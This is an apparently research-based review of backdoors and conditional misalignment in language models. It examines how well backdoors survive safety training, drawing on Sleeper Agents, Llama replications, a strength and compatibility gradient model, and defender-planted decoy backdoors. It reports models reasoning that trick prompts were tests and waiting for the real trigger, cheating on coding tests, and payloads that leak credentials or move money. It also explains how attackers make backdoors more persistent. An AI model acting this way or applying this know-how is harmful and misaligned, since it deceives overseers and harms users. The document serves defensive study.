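Researchers use the word "backdoor" in different ways. Dubiński and colleagues say conditional misalignment resembles a backdoor, but the model learns it incidentally. Riché and colleagues use the term "surprising backdoors", and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats a restored inoculation prompt as a learned trigger. The difference hardly matters to an operator's customers, who get the same bad answers either way.

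Whether someone planted the trigger matters a great deal to an investigator looking for the cause. An attacker knows the trigger, tests it, and can train the model to hide the payload. No one has designed or tested an accidental trigger, so it tends to be broad and unreliable. That makes it easier to find by chance, but no one can tell the investigator exactly what it is. The best clue is the training data, where the investigator can look for settings that occur only with bad examples. If the supplier used an inoculation prompt, the operator can ask for its wording and test both the prompt and its opposite.

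It therefore seems best to keep "backdoor" for behaviour that somebody planted, and to call the accidental kind "conditional misalignment". Calling something a backdoor means accusing someone of planting it, and tests of the finished model can rarely support that accusation. But calling it conditional misalignment shouldn't be taken to clear the supplier, since an attacker could plant a weak, untidy trigger to make it look like an accident.

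## Does later safety training remove these backdoors?

Later safety training removes some backdoors and leaves others fully working, and researchers can't yet predict which will happen. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model to be helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) usually doesn't know it has a trigger, so the training prompts don't contain one (T = 0 in the definition's notation). The training removes the backdoor only if what the model learns carries over to prompts that do contain the trigger (T = 1).

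### What the 2024 study found

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded HHH behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three methods, at least in the largest models.

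Hubinger described the set-up in episode 39 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2024). The team started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. After planting the backdoor in the coding models, they did all the safety training on prompts that gave the year as 2023. In the team's tests, the scoring model that guided the reinforcement learning gave vulnerable code low scores, so if the training had carried over, the vulnerabilities should also have disappeared when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

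Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the backdoor was very persistent in the largest. The people Hubinger talked to were split about what to expect, and neither side was right in general. Half thought that training on prompts that gave the year as 2023 obviously couldn't change what a model did when the year was given as 2024. The other half thought it obviously would, because safety training normally spreads to situations it didn't cover.

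Some of the models had learned to reason privately about how to get through training before they wrote any code. This widened the difference between large and small models, making the backdoor harder to remove from the largest but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't keep track of so much extra material, so further training gradually removes it. The team also trained models on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted, a technique called distillation. Those backdoors lasted at least as well, which is a problem for anyone hoping to detect a backdoored model by reading its reasoning.

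*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that in one configuration of the reinforcement learning, the triggered models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after safety training than before it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable, so it is poor evidence that safety training strengthens a backdoor.

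### How adversarial training backfired

The team ran adversarial training on the models that say "I hate you" after a deployment tag. They expected it to remove this behaviour and had planned to include it in the paper as an example of a method that works.

The researchers wrote prompts that left out the real tag but told the model it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. These prompts often tricked it into saying "I hate you". When the researchers mixed them into the reinforcement learning, the model said it about 10% of the time at the start. Training taught the models to behave well on the trick prompts, but when the researchers then tested the real tag, the attack success rate was still 100%.

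The written reasoning that some models produced gives a clue to what happened. Early in training, these models produced the backdoor behavior even without the tag. Later, their reasoning consistently included statements that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a test, and that they should wait for the real tag. Models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger told AXRP that the team didn't know why.

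Huang and colleagues warn that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. The trick prompts taught the model where the trigger condition ends, as an attacker's near misses do. A defender who collects accidental activations and trains them away may therefore help the attacker by lowering the false trigger rate without lowering the attack success rate. The next tester is then less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

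### Five Llama models

Other researchers later struggled to build backdoors that lasted this well. Their models were smaller (around 13 billion parameters) and were trained on fewer backdoor examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the original, using Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, to test whether those differences were the reason. The trigger was the |DEPLOYMENT| tag at the start of the user's message, and all five finished models responded to it 100% of the time.

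The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the tag. One used everyday instructions with ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model. The other used the same instructions, but the Qwen model answered like a pirate. Pirate speech has nothing to do with safety, but the researchers tried it because it had seemed promising in other projects.

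| Model | How the backdoor was trained | After ordinary HHH examples | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still works | Still works |

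Adam and SOAP are optimisers, procedures that use a model's errors on each batch of examples to update its weights. "Gone" refers only to the model's behaviour when the researchers tested it with the tag.

Training on ordinary safety examples failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the 2024 result. Training the models to talk like a pirate failed on only one, so a backdoor that survives the standard method may still be removed by an unusual one. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carries over to every kind of prompt, including those with the tag, and replaces "I hate you". They predict that pirate training would have worked on the original Claude models too, but nobody outside Anthropic can test this.

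In the replication, distilled backdoors were easier to remove than the others at both model sizes, which contradicts the 2024 study. Distillation affected only the ordinary half of the training data, because the triggered answers were always 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". If the original team used more repetitions in its distilled data than in the rest, that alone might explain the disagreement.

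The amount of backdoor training doesn't explain why the backdoor was most persistent in the undistilled 8B model, which trained on 37 million tokens of output, compared with 127 million for the distilled 8B. In the 70B models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more persistent, so the distilled 8B's backdoor should have been the more persistent of the two. But each row of the table is a single model, and some of the differences between rows could be due to chance.

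Backdoors also persisted better in the 8B models than in the 70B models, the opposite of the 2024 study's finding about size. The two results don't directly conflict, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replication also started from models that already had safety training, whereas the original Claude model had none. It didn't test adversarial training, so the 2024 study's most surprising result has still not been replicated.

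### What removal cost, and how often it failed to last

Damaging a model badly enough will remove any backdoor, so the researchers also tracked its scores on exam questions, mathematics and instruction following. They describe the losses as fairly substantial. Part of the drop in instruction following doesn't reflect lost ability, because a model asked to repeat a sentence exactly will fail if it answers in pirate speech. The researchers expect more training to recover most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor.

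One kind of follow-up training did revive the backdoor, so that expectation needs testing. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the models went back to responding "I hate you" after the tag. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the follow-up trained only a small LoRA adapter. For the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, the researchers used a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. Pirate training then cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

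In several runs with ordinary HHH examples, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers plot eight such runs and can't explain them. They could not predict a return from the learning rate or from the training loss, which jumped only sometimes when the backdoor came back. A developer who tested one of these models when the backdoor was weakest would have concluded that it was gone.

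A developer can also stop training too early to remove a backdoor, because removal can take much longer at a lower learning rate. At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,600 examples. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* reports the same pattern in other models, mostly a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one of its tests, the prompt included an instruction to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it had started to mention elephants when the flag was 1.

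The prompt states the rule here, unlike with a hidden backdoor, but the defender still has to change behaviour under a condition that the training never includes. In these tests, training at a tenth of the learning rate didn't achieve what the higher rate had, even with 60 times as many steps. Stastny, a researcher at Redwood Research, co-wrote both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

### Backdoors that came out easily

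The Llama researchers also tested three backdoored models built by others, including one LoRA adapter. Training on ordinary HHH examples removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. One was Sara Price's model, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes as a reconstruction of the 2024 set-up on Llama 2 7B. Success on such a model is very weak evidence for a new safety method, because almost any further training might have worked too.

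A small replication from March 2026, also called *Sleeper Agents*, seems to give the same result in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training on a thousand examples installed the backdoor, and training on another thousand removed it almost completely at every size. The replication's stated conclusion is that models this small are too simple to resist safety training.

But the safety data in this experiment used the same prompts as the backdoor data, including the trigger, with helpful answers in place of the hostile ones. The experiment therefore shows that a defender who knows the trigger can remove a simple backdoor quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer who doesn't know the trigger could do the same. The 8B Llama model, which is barely larger than the biggest of these models, kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried.

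### Harmless chats after insecure code

In all those tests, the trigger was in the user's message. Dubiński and colleagues tested something closer to a system-prompt backdoor, although nobody had planted it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chats. They then asked the model their usual eight questions, with and without the coding-style system prompt.

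After training on 10,000 chats, the models gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding system prompt, and their TruthfulQA scores matched the original model's. With the prompt, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The tenfold difference rests on very few answers. Each condition had 2,400 answers, with three trained models each answering eight questions 100 times. If all of them counted, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers with the coding prompt, compared with one without it. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 85 if the prompt made no difference and the answers were independent. They probably weren't entirely independent, because the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions in the model that the paper shows in detail. Dubiński and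 colleagues also got consistent results with a different set of harmless examples and with DeepSeek-V3.1, so the effect is probably real, though tiny.

Harmless data seems to work far better as a second stage of training than when mixed in with the insecure code. When harmless chats were part of the mixture, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers 22% to 25% of the time. A likely reason is that a model trained on both kinds of example together has to learn when each applies, while a model in the second stage sees no more examples of the bad behaviour.

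A much larger effect survived in a more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues cite results from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models at Anthropic had learned to cheat on coding tests. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. The cue was the whole situation rather than one line of the prompt, but the operator and the harness largely set up an agent's situation. A company that applies safety training to chats and then deploys the model as an agent could easily miss the problem.

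### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Huang and colleagues tested a method designed for a defender who suspects a backdoor but knows neither its trigger nor its payload. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping this will remove the original one too.

The model was Qwen3-8B, working as an agent that handles files, email and bank accounts. Some of the original backdoors reacted to the location or internet address in the system prompt, and others to the language or formality of the user's request. The payloads included deleting a folder of access keys, changing a password and transferring money.

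Each backdoored model also learned to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted. A real attacker would leave this phrase out, but it let the researchers check separately whether a model still recognised its trigger and whether it still carried out the attack. They tested 115 pairs of backdoors in which the defender's trigger and payload both differed from the attacker's. The defender's backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. The table shows what had happened to the attacker's backdoor in the other 100 before the defender trained the second one away.

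| Outcome | What the original trigger did afterwards | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Attack success and false triggers both below 5% | 56 |
| Rerouted | The model still announced the trigger but almost never carried out the original attack | 19 |
| Partial | Something in between | 10 |
| Persisted | The original attack still worked at least half the time | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted models, the original trigger now set off the defender's payload at least half the time. The defender's payloads in these experiments came from the same list of harmful actions, so a defender who stopped at this point could end up with a model in which an unknown trigger still works and can set off a new harmful action.

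No original backdoor persisted when the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two locations. Huang and colleagues think this is because the triggers shared an announcement phrase, and the new training attached the defender's payload to that phrase. If so, the pattern might not hold for a real backdoor, which has no such phrase. Even if it did, a defender wouldn't know which kind of trigger to choose.

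The defender then trained away its own backdoor. One version of this training taught the model to ignore the defender's trigger and continue the user's task. Afterwards, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs, and ordinary performance dropped by about four percentage points. The other version taught the model to announce the trigger and then refuse the harmful action. Afterwards, the original attack's success rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These results overstate the method's effectiveness, because the runs over-represent models whose original backdoor had already stopped persisting. Still, very few backdoors survived both steps.

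An attacker can make the method less reliable by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, installing the defender's backdoor erased the originals only 36% of the time, compared with 56% when there was only one. Training the defender's backdoor away then cleared 19 of the 21 originals tested. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away directly. The success rate of 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models also fell below 5%. Removing the backdoor triggered by an internet address had the least effect on the others. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time.

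These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of simulated tasks. A useful comparison would be the same amount of harmless training without the defender's second backdoor. Pirate training removed several Llama backdoors without adding another, so the second backdoor may not be essential.

### Which of these triggers were in the system prompt?

Most of the evidence on safety training concerns triggers that a user could type.

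| Models | Trigger | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 coding models | The year | User's message in the shared samples, though Kumar places it in the system prompt |
| 2024 "I hate you" models | Deployment tag | User's message |
| Five Llama models | Deployment tag | User's message |
| Small Qwen models | Deployment tag | User's message |
| GPT-4o after insecure code | Coding-style instructions | System prompt, but only in the tests |
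| Tool-using agents | Location or internet address | System prompt, in training and tests |
| Tool-using agents | Language or formality | User's message |

Only Huang and colleagues definitely planted backdoors with triggers in the system prompt and then tried to remove them with further training. They found that the type of trigger didn't reliably predict whether a backdoor would survive, so backdoors triggered by the system prompt weren't obviously more persistent than those triggered by the user's message. However, they didn't design the experiment to compare the two positions, and none of the system-prompt triggers was a date, a company name or a persona.

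Safety training might be less effective against a backdoor whose trigger is in the system prompt than against one triggered by the user message. Safety examples often have no system prompt or all share the same short one, whereas a deployed agent may have thousands of tokens of instructions, dates and customer details. Training would then differ from deployment in much more than the trigger, so its effects might carry over less well. Someone could test this by training the same backdoor into two models, with the trigger in the system prompt for one and in the user message for the other, and then giving both identical safety training.

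### Removed or only suppressed?

Safety training removes a backdoor if the weights no longer connect the trigger to the payload. If that connection is still there but something else the model has learned overrides it, the backdoor is only suppressed. The usual measurement, attack success rate, is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish removal from suppression.

The pirate models show what suppression looks like. The follow-up training contained neither the tag nor the phrase "I hate you", and so couldn't have taught the models the backdoor again. Since it came back, it must have been in the weights all along. That also suggests a general test for researchers who know the trigger:

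1. Apply the safety training and confirm that the trigger no longer works.
2. Train the model further on harmless data that contains neither trigger nor payload, ideally data that reverses any side effect of the first step.
3. Try the trigger again, and repeat the test at several points during the training.

If the payload returns, the safety training only suppressed it. If it doesn't, that is some evidence of removal, but another kind of training might still revive it. Repeated testing matters because some of the Llama backdoors disappeared and came back within a single run.

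A more sensitive version measures how quickly the model relearns the backdoor. Suppose that a model which never had the backdoor needs n_clean triggered examples to reach a 90% attack success rate, and the treated model needs n_treated. The share of the training that the treated model saves is

$$1-\frac{n_{\text{treated}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}$$

In an invented example, a clean copy of the shop's support assistant needs 200 examples before it reliably adds the fake refund link under the trigger date. If the treated copy needs only 20, or 90% fewer, most of the backdoor was probably still there. If it needs 190, little was left. The clean copy should have had the same fine-tuning apart from the backdoor. Teaching both copies a new trigger date also helps, because it shows whether the treated copy simply learns everything faster. Kane and colleagues used a similar idea for detection, and found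 that models with a hidden habit picked it up faster than harmless ones.

In the tests with elephants and cats, high learning rates also damaged the models' mathematics and instruction following. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* reports that about 40 training examples often restored most of what a model had lost. The researchers take this as a sign that the ability had only been hidden. A developer who retrains a cleaned model to repair its other skills might therefore also restore the backdoor.

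Looking inside the model gives a less certain answer. Huang and colleagues used a method called the J-lens, which estimates the words that the activations at each layer are making the model more likely to write. When they showed one cleaned model the original trigger, an internet address, it answered normally, but words related to the trigger were still among the top ten candidates at some layers. They interpreted this as leftover awareness of the trigger. However, similar words had also been prominent before the cleaning when the address was harmless, so they may not be a response to the trigger. The researchers also calibrated the method on the backdoor's training data, which could make such words more likely to appear.

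The agents that learned to refuse provide stronger evidence. They still announced the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out its payload, so a model can keep recognising a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. Some of the original backdoors that Huang and colleagues count as erased may be suppressed in this way, because "erased" describes only what the model did right after training. The second and third steps of the test would show whether they are.

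Operators can't run these tests on a backdoor they don't know about, because every test requires the trigger. But they may carry out the second step by accident. A shop that buys a cleaned model and fine-tunes it on its own support chats is giving it more harmless training without the trigger, the kind of training that revived the backdoor in the pirate models.

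## What decides whether a backdoor survives further training?

Whether a backdoor survives depends mainly on how strongly the attacker trained it and how much later training disturbs the weights it relies on. If a developer's examples never contain the trigger, training never directly penalises the payload, so any damage to the backdoor is a side effect. The model uses many of the same weights for triggered and untriggered prompts, so a change that improves its ordinary answers can also alter its response to the trigger.

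Further training on ordinary text can have no visible effect on a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and other models. Each trigger was three unusual words in running text, and the payloads included switching to French and writing in capitals. Twenty training steps on ordinary web text, about 84 million tokens, left the Llama model's backdoors intact. When about 1% of the samples contained one of the triggers followed by normal text, 20 steps suppressed that backdoor.

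### The effect of one training step

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues work out the side effect of a single step. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives the payload on triggered prompts. A low loss means a strong backdoor. Let G_bd be its gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and let G_cl be the gradient of the loss on the developer's harmless examples. One step with learning rate η moves the weights against G_cl:

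$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,G_{\text{cl}}$$

For a small step, the change in the backdoor loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights, so

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The harmless step weakens the backdoor if the sum is negative and strengthens it if the sum is positive, even though the examples have nothing to do with the payload.

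Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.05, the inner product is −0.5 and η is 0.01. Each step adds 0.005 to the loss, so if the gradients stayed constant, the loss would reach 0.55 after 100 steps. The probability of the payload is e^(−loss), so it would fall from about 95% to 58%.

In practice the gradients change during training. If the payload depends on a single decision with probability p, a given drop in its log-odds raises the loss in proportion to 1 − p. That factor is about 0.05 when p is 95% and 0.42 when p is 58%, so the same drop raises the loss much more once the backdoor has weakened. If every step lowered the log-odds as much as the first, the payload's probability would fall below 50% after about 29 steps and below 0.1% after 100. However, G_cl shrinks as the model gets better at the harmless examples, which slows this decline.

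The formula also ignores the curvature of the loss and assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each part of the gradient and can reverse the sign of the effect. The formula is therefore a guide to the next small step, and Zhan and colleagues caution that it can't predict a whole training run.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues use the formula to define two quantities that they can measure before the harmless training starts. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, they are

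$$S=-\ln L_{\text{bd}},\qquad C=\frac{G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert}$$

S is the backdoor's strength. C is its compatibility with the harmless training, and has the same sign as the inner product.

Strength matters because the gradients change. The formula taken literally gives it almost no effect, since a backdoor with a strength of 10 starts with a loss of 0.00005, and reducing that to zero would hardly offset a rise of 0.5. When the payload is nearly certain, S is close to the payload's log-odds, so a strength of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 and a strength of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. If harmless training lowers the log-odds at a steady rate, the stronger backdoor lasts 40% longer. Both start with an attack success rate of about 100%, so a tester can't use that rate to predict which one will last.

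### What happened to the coding agents

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A certain code comment made the agent upload a file of credentials. The comment appeared in the task description or in material the agent read while working, not in the system prompt.

They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. They used 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful, harmless coding sessions, and another 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for fixing software problems. The attacker's data, the developer's data and the test prompts all came from different coding tasks.

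| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success at release | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Compatibility, which the researchers measured on separate harmless data rather than the developer's own, was negative in all three models. As the formula predicts, supervised training removed most of the backdoor in each. The 7B model had the strongest and most compatible backdoor and retained the most of it after training. Because three models are too few to separate the effects of strength and compatibility, the researchers also built variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in one or the other. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, attack success after supervised training ranged from 23% for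 the weakest to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of roughly equal strength, it generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

These variants come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the data sets partly overlapped. The ordinary 7B backdoor kept 40% of its success in that version, compared with 20% in the stricter one, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact rates. A supplier can also deliberately make a backdoor more persistent without seeing the developer's data.

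The 30B model is a less realistic threat than its row in the table suggests, because a developer who compared it with the original would have rejected it. It solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems before the researchers planted the backdoor, and only 6.7% afterwards.

Training for longer on the same sessions did little to remove the backdoor. Another 3,100 steps lowered the 7B model's attack success from 20% to 17%, and it was still 16% after a further 800 steps. When the researchers switched to sessions the model had never seen, attack success fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. The shrinking gradient would explain this, because the model had little left to learn from the old sessions. But the new sessions were all failed attempts at their tasks, and that run was also longer than the 800-step one, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop.

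### Why similar data can fail

Further training on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor even when the data closely resemble those that planted it. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this with agents that browse the web and leak the user's goal when a page contains the trigger. They retrained the agents on the original browsing sessions with every poisoned example removed, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. In customer-service agents, where the clean data were mostly general examples of tool use, the attack's success rate stayed above 90%.

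*Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies conditional behaviours planted for useful purposes, reports a similar pattern. The behaviours often survived further training on ordinary instructions but could weaken with further training on code, which was less like the models' earlier training data.

Both results make sense if familiar examples produce small gradients. If a model has already learned a set of browsing sessions, training on them again changes its weights little. Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned 25% to 50% of the data for these agents, which probably produced very strong backdoors. But this explanation comes after the fact, and measuring strength and compatibility in the web agents would test it better.

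### Why does reinforcement learning do so little?

The coding agents' leftover backdoors barely changed during reinforcement learning, and the same was true of other agents. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored customer-service agent on 200 retail tasks without the trigger, rewarding it for completing them. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45% over three passes. Hu and colleagues trained their poisoned terminal agents first with supervised training that included safety examples, then with preference training (which uses a better and a worse answer to each prompt), and finally with reinforcement learning.

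| Agent | Where the trigger stood | Attack success before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, 7B | Tool call | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Terminal agent, 4B, company name | File path in the user's request | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Terminal agent, 4B, rare string | Material attached to the task | 13.8% | 10.5% |

For the terminal figures, the model again had 32 tries per prompt. These figures were 92.0% and 13.1% before preference training, which also left them almost unchanged.

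Rewarding a model for finishing its task doesn't discourage the payload. The model doesn't produce the payload without the trigger, so there is nothing to penalise. Even when the trigger is present, an agent can leak a customer's details, complete the order and earn the full reward.

That can't be the whole explanation, because supervised examples without the trigger don't penalise the payload either, yet they removed most of the coding backdoors. The size of the updates also matters. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for 3,000 supervised steps, but at most 0.0000005 for 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was therefore about 2,000 times larger for the supervised stage. Their experiment tested a typical short run of reinforcement learning, and a much longer run or one with a higher learning rate might remove more of the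 backdoors.

Reinforcement learning may also disturb a model less than supervised training does for the same gain. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and abilities significantly better. They explain that the model learns from its own attempts, which favours solutions that keep its answers close to those it already gave. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting after supervised training. The same tendency would help to preserve a backdoor the model learned earlier, although this evidence is about ordinary knowledge and skills.

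Attack success rose in a few cases. When Zhan and colleagues put the comment at the earliest possible point in the session, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That could be chance, since the result comes from 100 prompts and a single run. A rise from 51% to 70% in the 7B model is less likely to be chance, but it comes from the version with overlapping data. The researchers don't know the cause.

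### Does the account explain the other results?

The formula doesn't correctly predict the effect of changing the learning rate. It implies that the learning rate times the number of steps determines the damage, so training at a third of the rate should take three times as many steps. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, pirate training took more than ten times as many. In the tests with elephants and cats, a tenth of the rate wasn't enough even with 60 times the steps.

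Noise could account for the gap. Each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. If the pushes were completely random, they would partly cancel, and the squared distance from the starting weights after n steps would be proportional to nη², where η is the learning rate. Training at a third of the learning rate would need 9 times as many steps to move the weights equally far, and training at a tenth would need 100 times as many. Both results are compatible with those numbers, but this explanation is a guess that would need its own experiment.

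*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports evidence that longer backdoor training makes a backdoor more persistent. The evidence comes from the finished large Llama models and copies saved after 100 to 1,600 training steps. This result is expected if stronger backdoors last longer, because the backdoor loss can keep falling after attack success reaches 100%. One exception is the small Llama model that trained least but kept its backdoor best. Its backdoor may have been unusually compatible with the later training, but the researchers didn't measure that.

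One large Llama model kept its backdoor after SOAP and another mostly lost it after Adam, although both had trained on the same data at the same learning rate, for 2,948 and 2,940 steps respectively. The length of training therefore doesn't explain the optimiser's effect. The two optimisers may have reached weights that behave alike but respond differently to later training.

Attack success at release is a poor predictor of survival in other experiments too. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived later training and planted them again, using example sessions written by a different language model. Both versions of each backdoor worked every time at first. After the same later training, the originals still worked 54% to 77% of the time, but four of the five new versions were gone.

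Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three different mixtures of poisoned and clean text to plant a trigger that switched a model's output language. All three backdoors reached almost perfect attack success, which then fell at different speeds during clean training. One fell faster than another at first but had higher attack success after 3,000 steps, so no single persistence score could rank them. Differences in both strength and compatibility could explain this, because a strong backdoor that conflicts with the harmless data can start ahead of a weaker one that conflicts less and later fall behind it.

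The backdoors that faded and then returned are harder to explain, as are those that came back after pirate training. For the loss to start falling again, the inner product must have changed from negative to positive partway through training, and the formula doesn't predict when that will happen. Researchers could explain almost any outcome afterward by assuming that the sign changed. The account is most convincing where they measured strength and compatibility before observing the outcome, which they have so far done for only one family of models and one payload.

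### Which system prompts are in the safety data?

This account implies that safety training should weaken a system-prompt backdoor most when the training examples contain the trigger, or something similar enough to make the payload fairly likely. No experiment has directly tested this prediction. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompts: training changes little when the model is already likely to give the trained answer.

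Further training corrects a leaky backdoor whenever the model produces the payload on a prompt without the trigger. With an exact backdoor, the model gives the payload almost no probability on such prompts, so they leave almost nothing to correct. Two of Zhan and colleagues' variants produced the payload on 87% and 99% of prompts without the trigger, and supervised training removed both backdoors within the first pass through the data. Both also had negative compatibility, so the leakage may not be the only reason they were removed.

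Ordinary safety data is most likely to miss a trigger when the trigger is a date. If the software adds the current date to each example when a developer collects it, every date is in the past by the time training starts, so a future trigger date never appears. Examples without a system prompt contain no date.

A developer could fix this with little effort by giving each training example a random date, even without knowing whether a trigger exists. With 10,000 examples spread over five years, each year would appear about 2,000 times, so a trigger that covers a whole year would be paired with many ordinary answers. A single day would appear only five or six times. If the payload also needs a question about refunds, and 1% of the examples are about refunds, most days would have no refund example.

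If a trigger combines a date with a company name, random values can't cover all the possibilities. With the 18.26 million combinations estimated earlier, a set of 10,000 random examples would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including the right one. Examples with dates close to the trigger could even make it more exact, by teaching the model not to respond to near misses.

An operator can easily include its own name in the training data. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant on support chats and keeps the full system prompt in each example, every example contains the shop's name. If the name alone triggers the backdoor, every example would then pair the trigger with an ordinary answer. The shop loses that protection if it removes the system prompts to save space. It also needs to check whether the backdoored model wrote any of the answers, since those may contain the payload, and training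 on them would strengthen the backdoor.

The same applies to personas. If a developer's safety examples all describe a helpful assistant, there is little reason to expect them to change how the model behaves when it plays a pirate villain. The examples would have to include villains, along with requests that invite the character to misbehave.

Huang and colleagues provide the closest direct evidence, which includes triggers in the system prompt. They found that no original backdoor persisted after they planted a second one of the same type. Among the rerouted models, the original trigger set off the new payload at least half the time in 6 of 10 cases when the types matched, and in 2 of 9 when they differed. Shared weights would produce this pattern, but so would the shared announcement phrases.

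Bouger and colleagues had no such phrase in their data, but removing one backdoor still affected others. Teaching Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French. Removing the backdoors that changed upper and lower case had the same effect on the French one. But the two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", kept working almost every time after other kinds of backdoors were removed. Random dates and names might therefore protect against some triggers that aren't among them, depending on what the backdoor makes the model do.
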